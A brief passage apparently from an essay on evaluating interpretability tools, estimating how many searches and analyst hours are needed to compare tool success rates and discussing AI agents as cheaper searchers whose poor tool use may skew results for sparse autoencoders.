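Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of searches in which the two tools succeed. If one tool succeeds 40 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent, n is about 94. Five tools would then take about 235 hours of searching, or six weeks' work for one person. Detecting a difference between 50 and 60 per cent would take about four times as long. The actual number of searches and hours would be somewhat higher, because searches by the same analyst are not independent.

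AI agents could do many more searches than people at lower cost, and a new copy of an agent has no memory of the previous answer. But Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent often ignored useful tools or used them badly, so a poor result for SAEs could reflect how the agent uses tools. Testing people and agents on the same datasets would show whether the tools rank in the same order for both.
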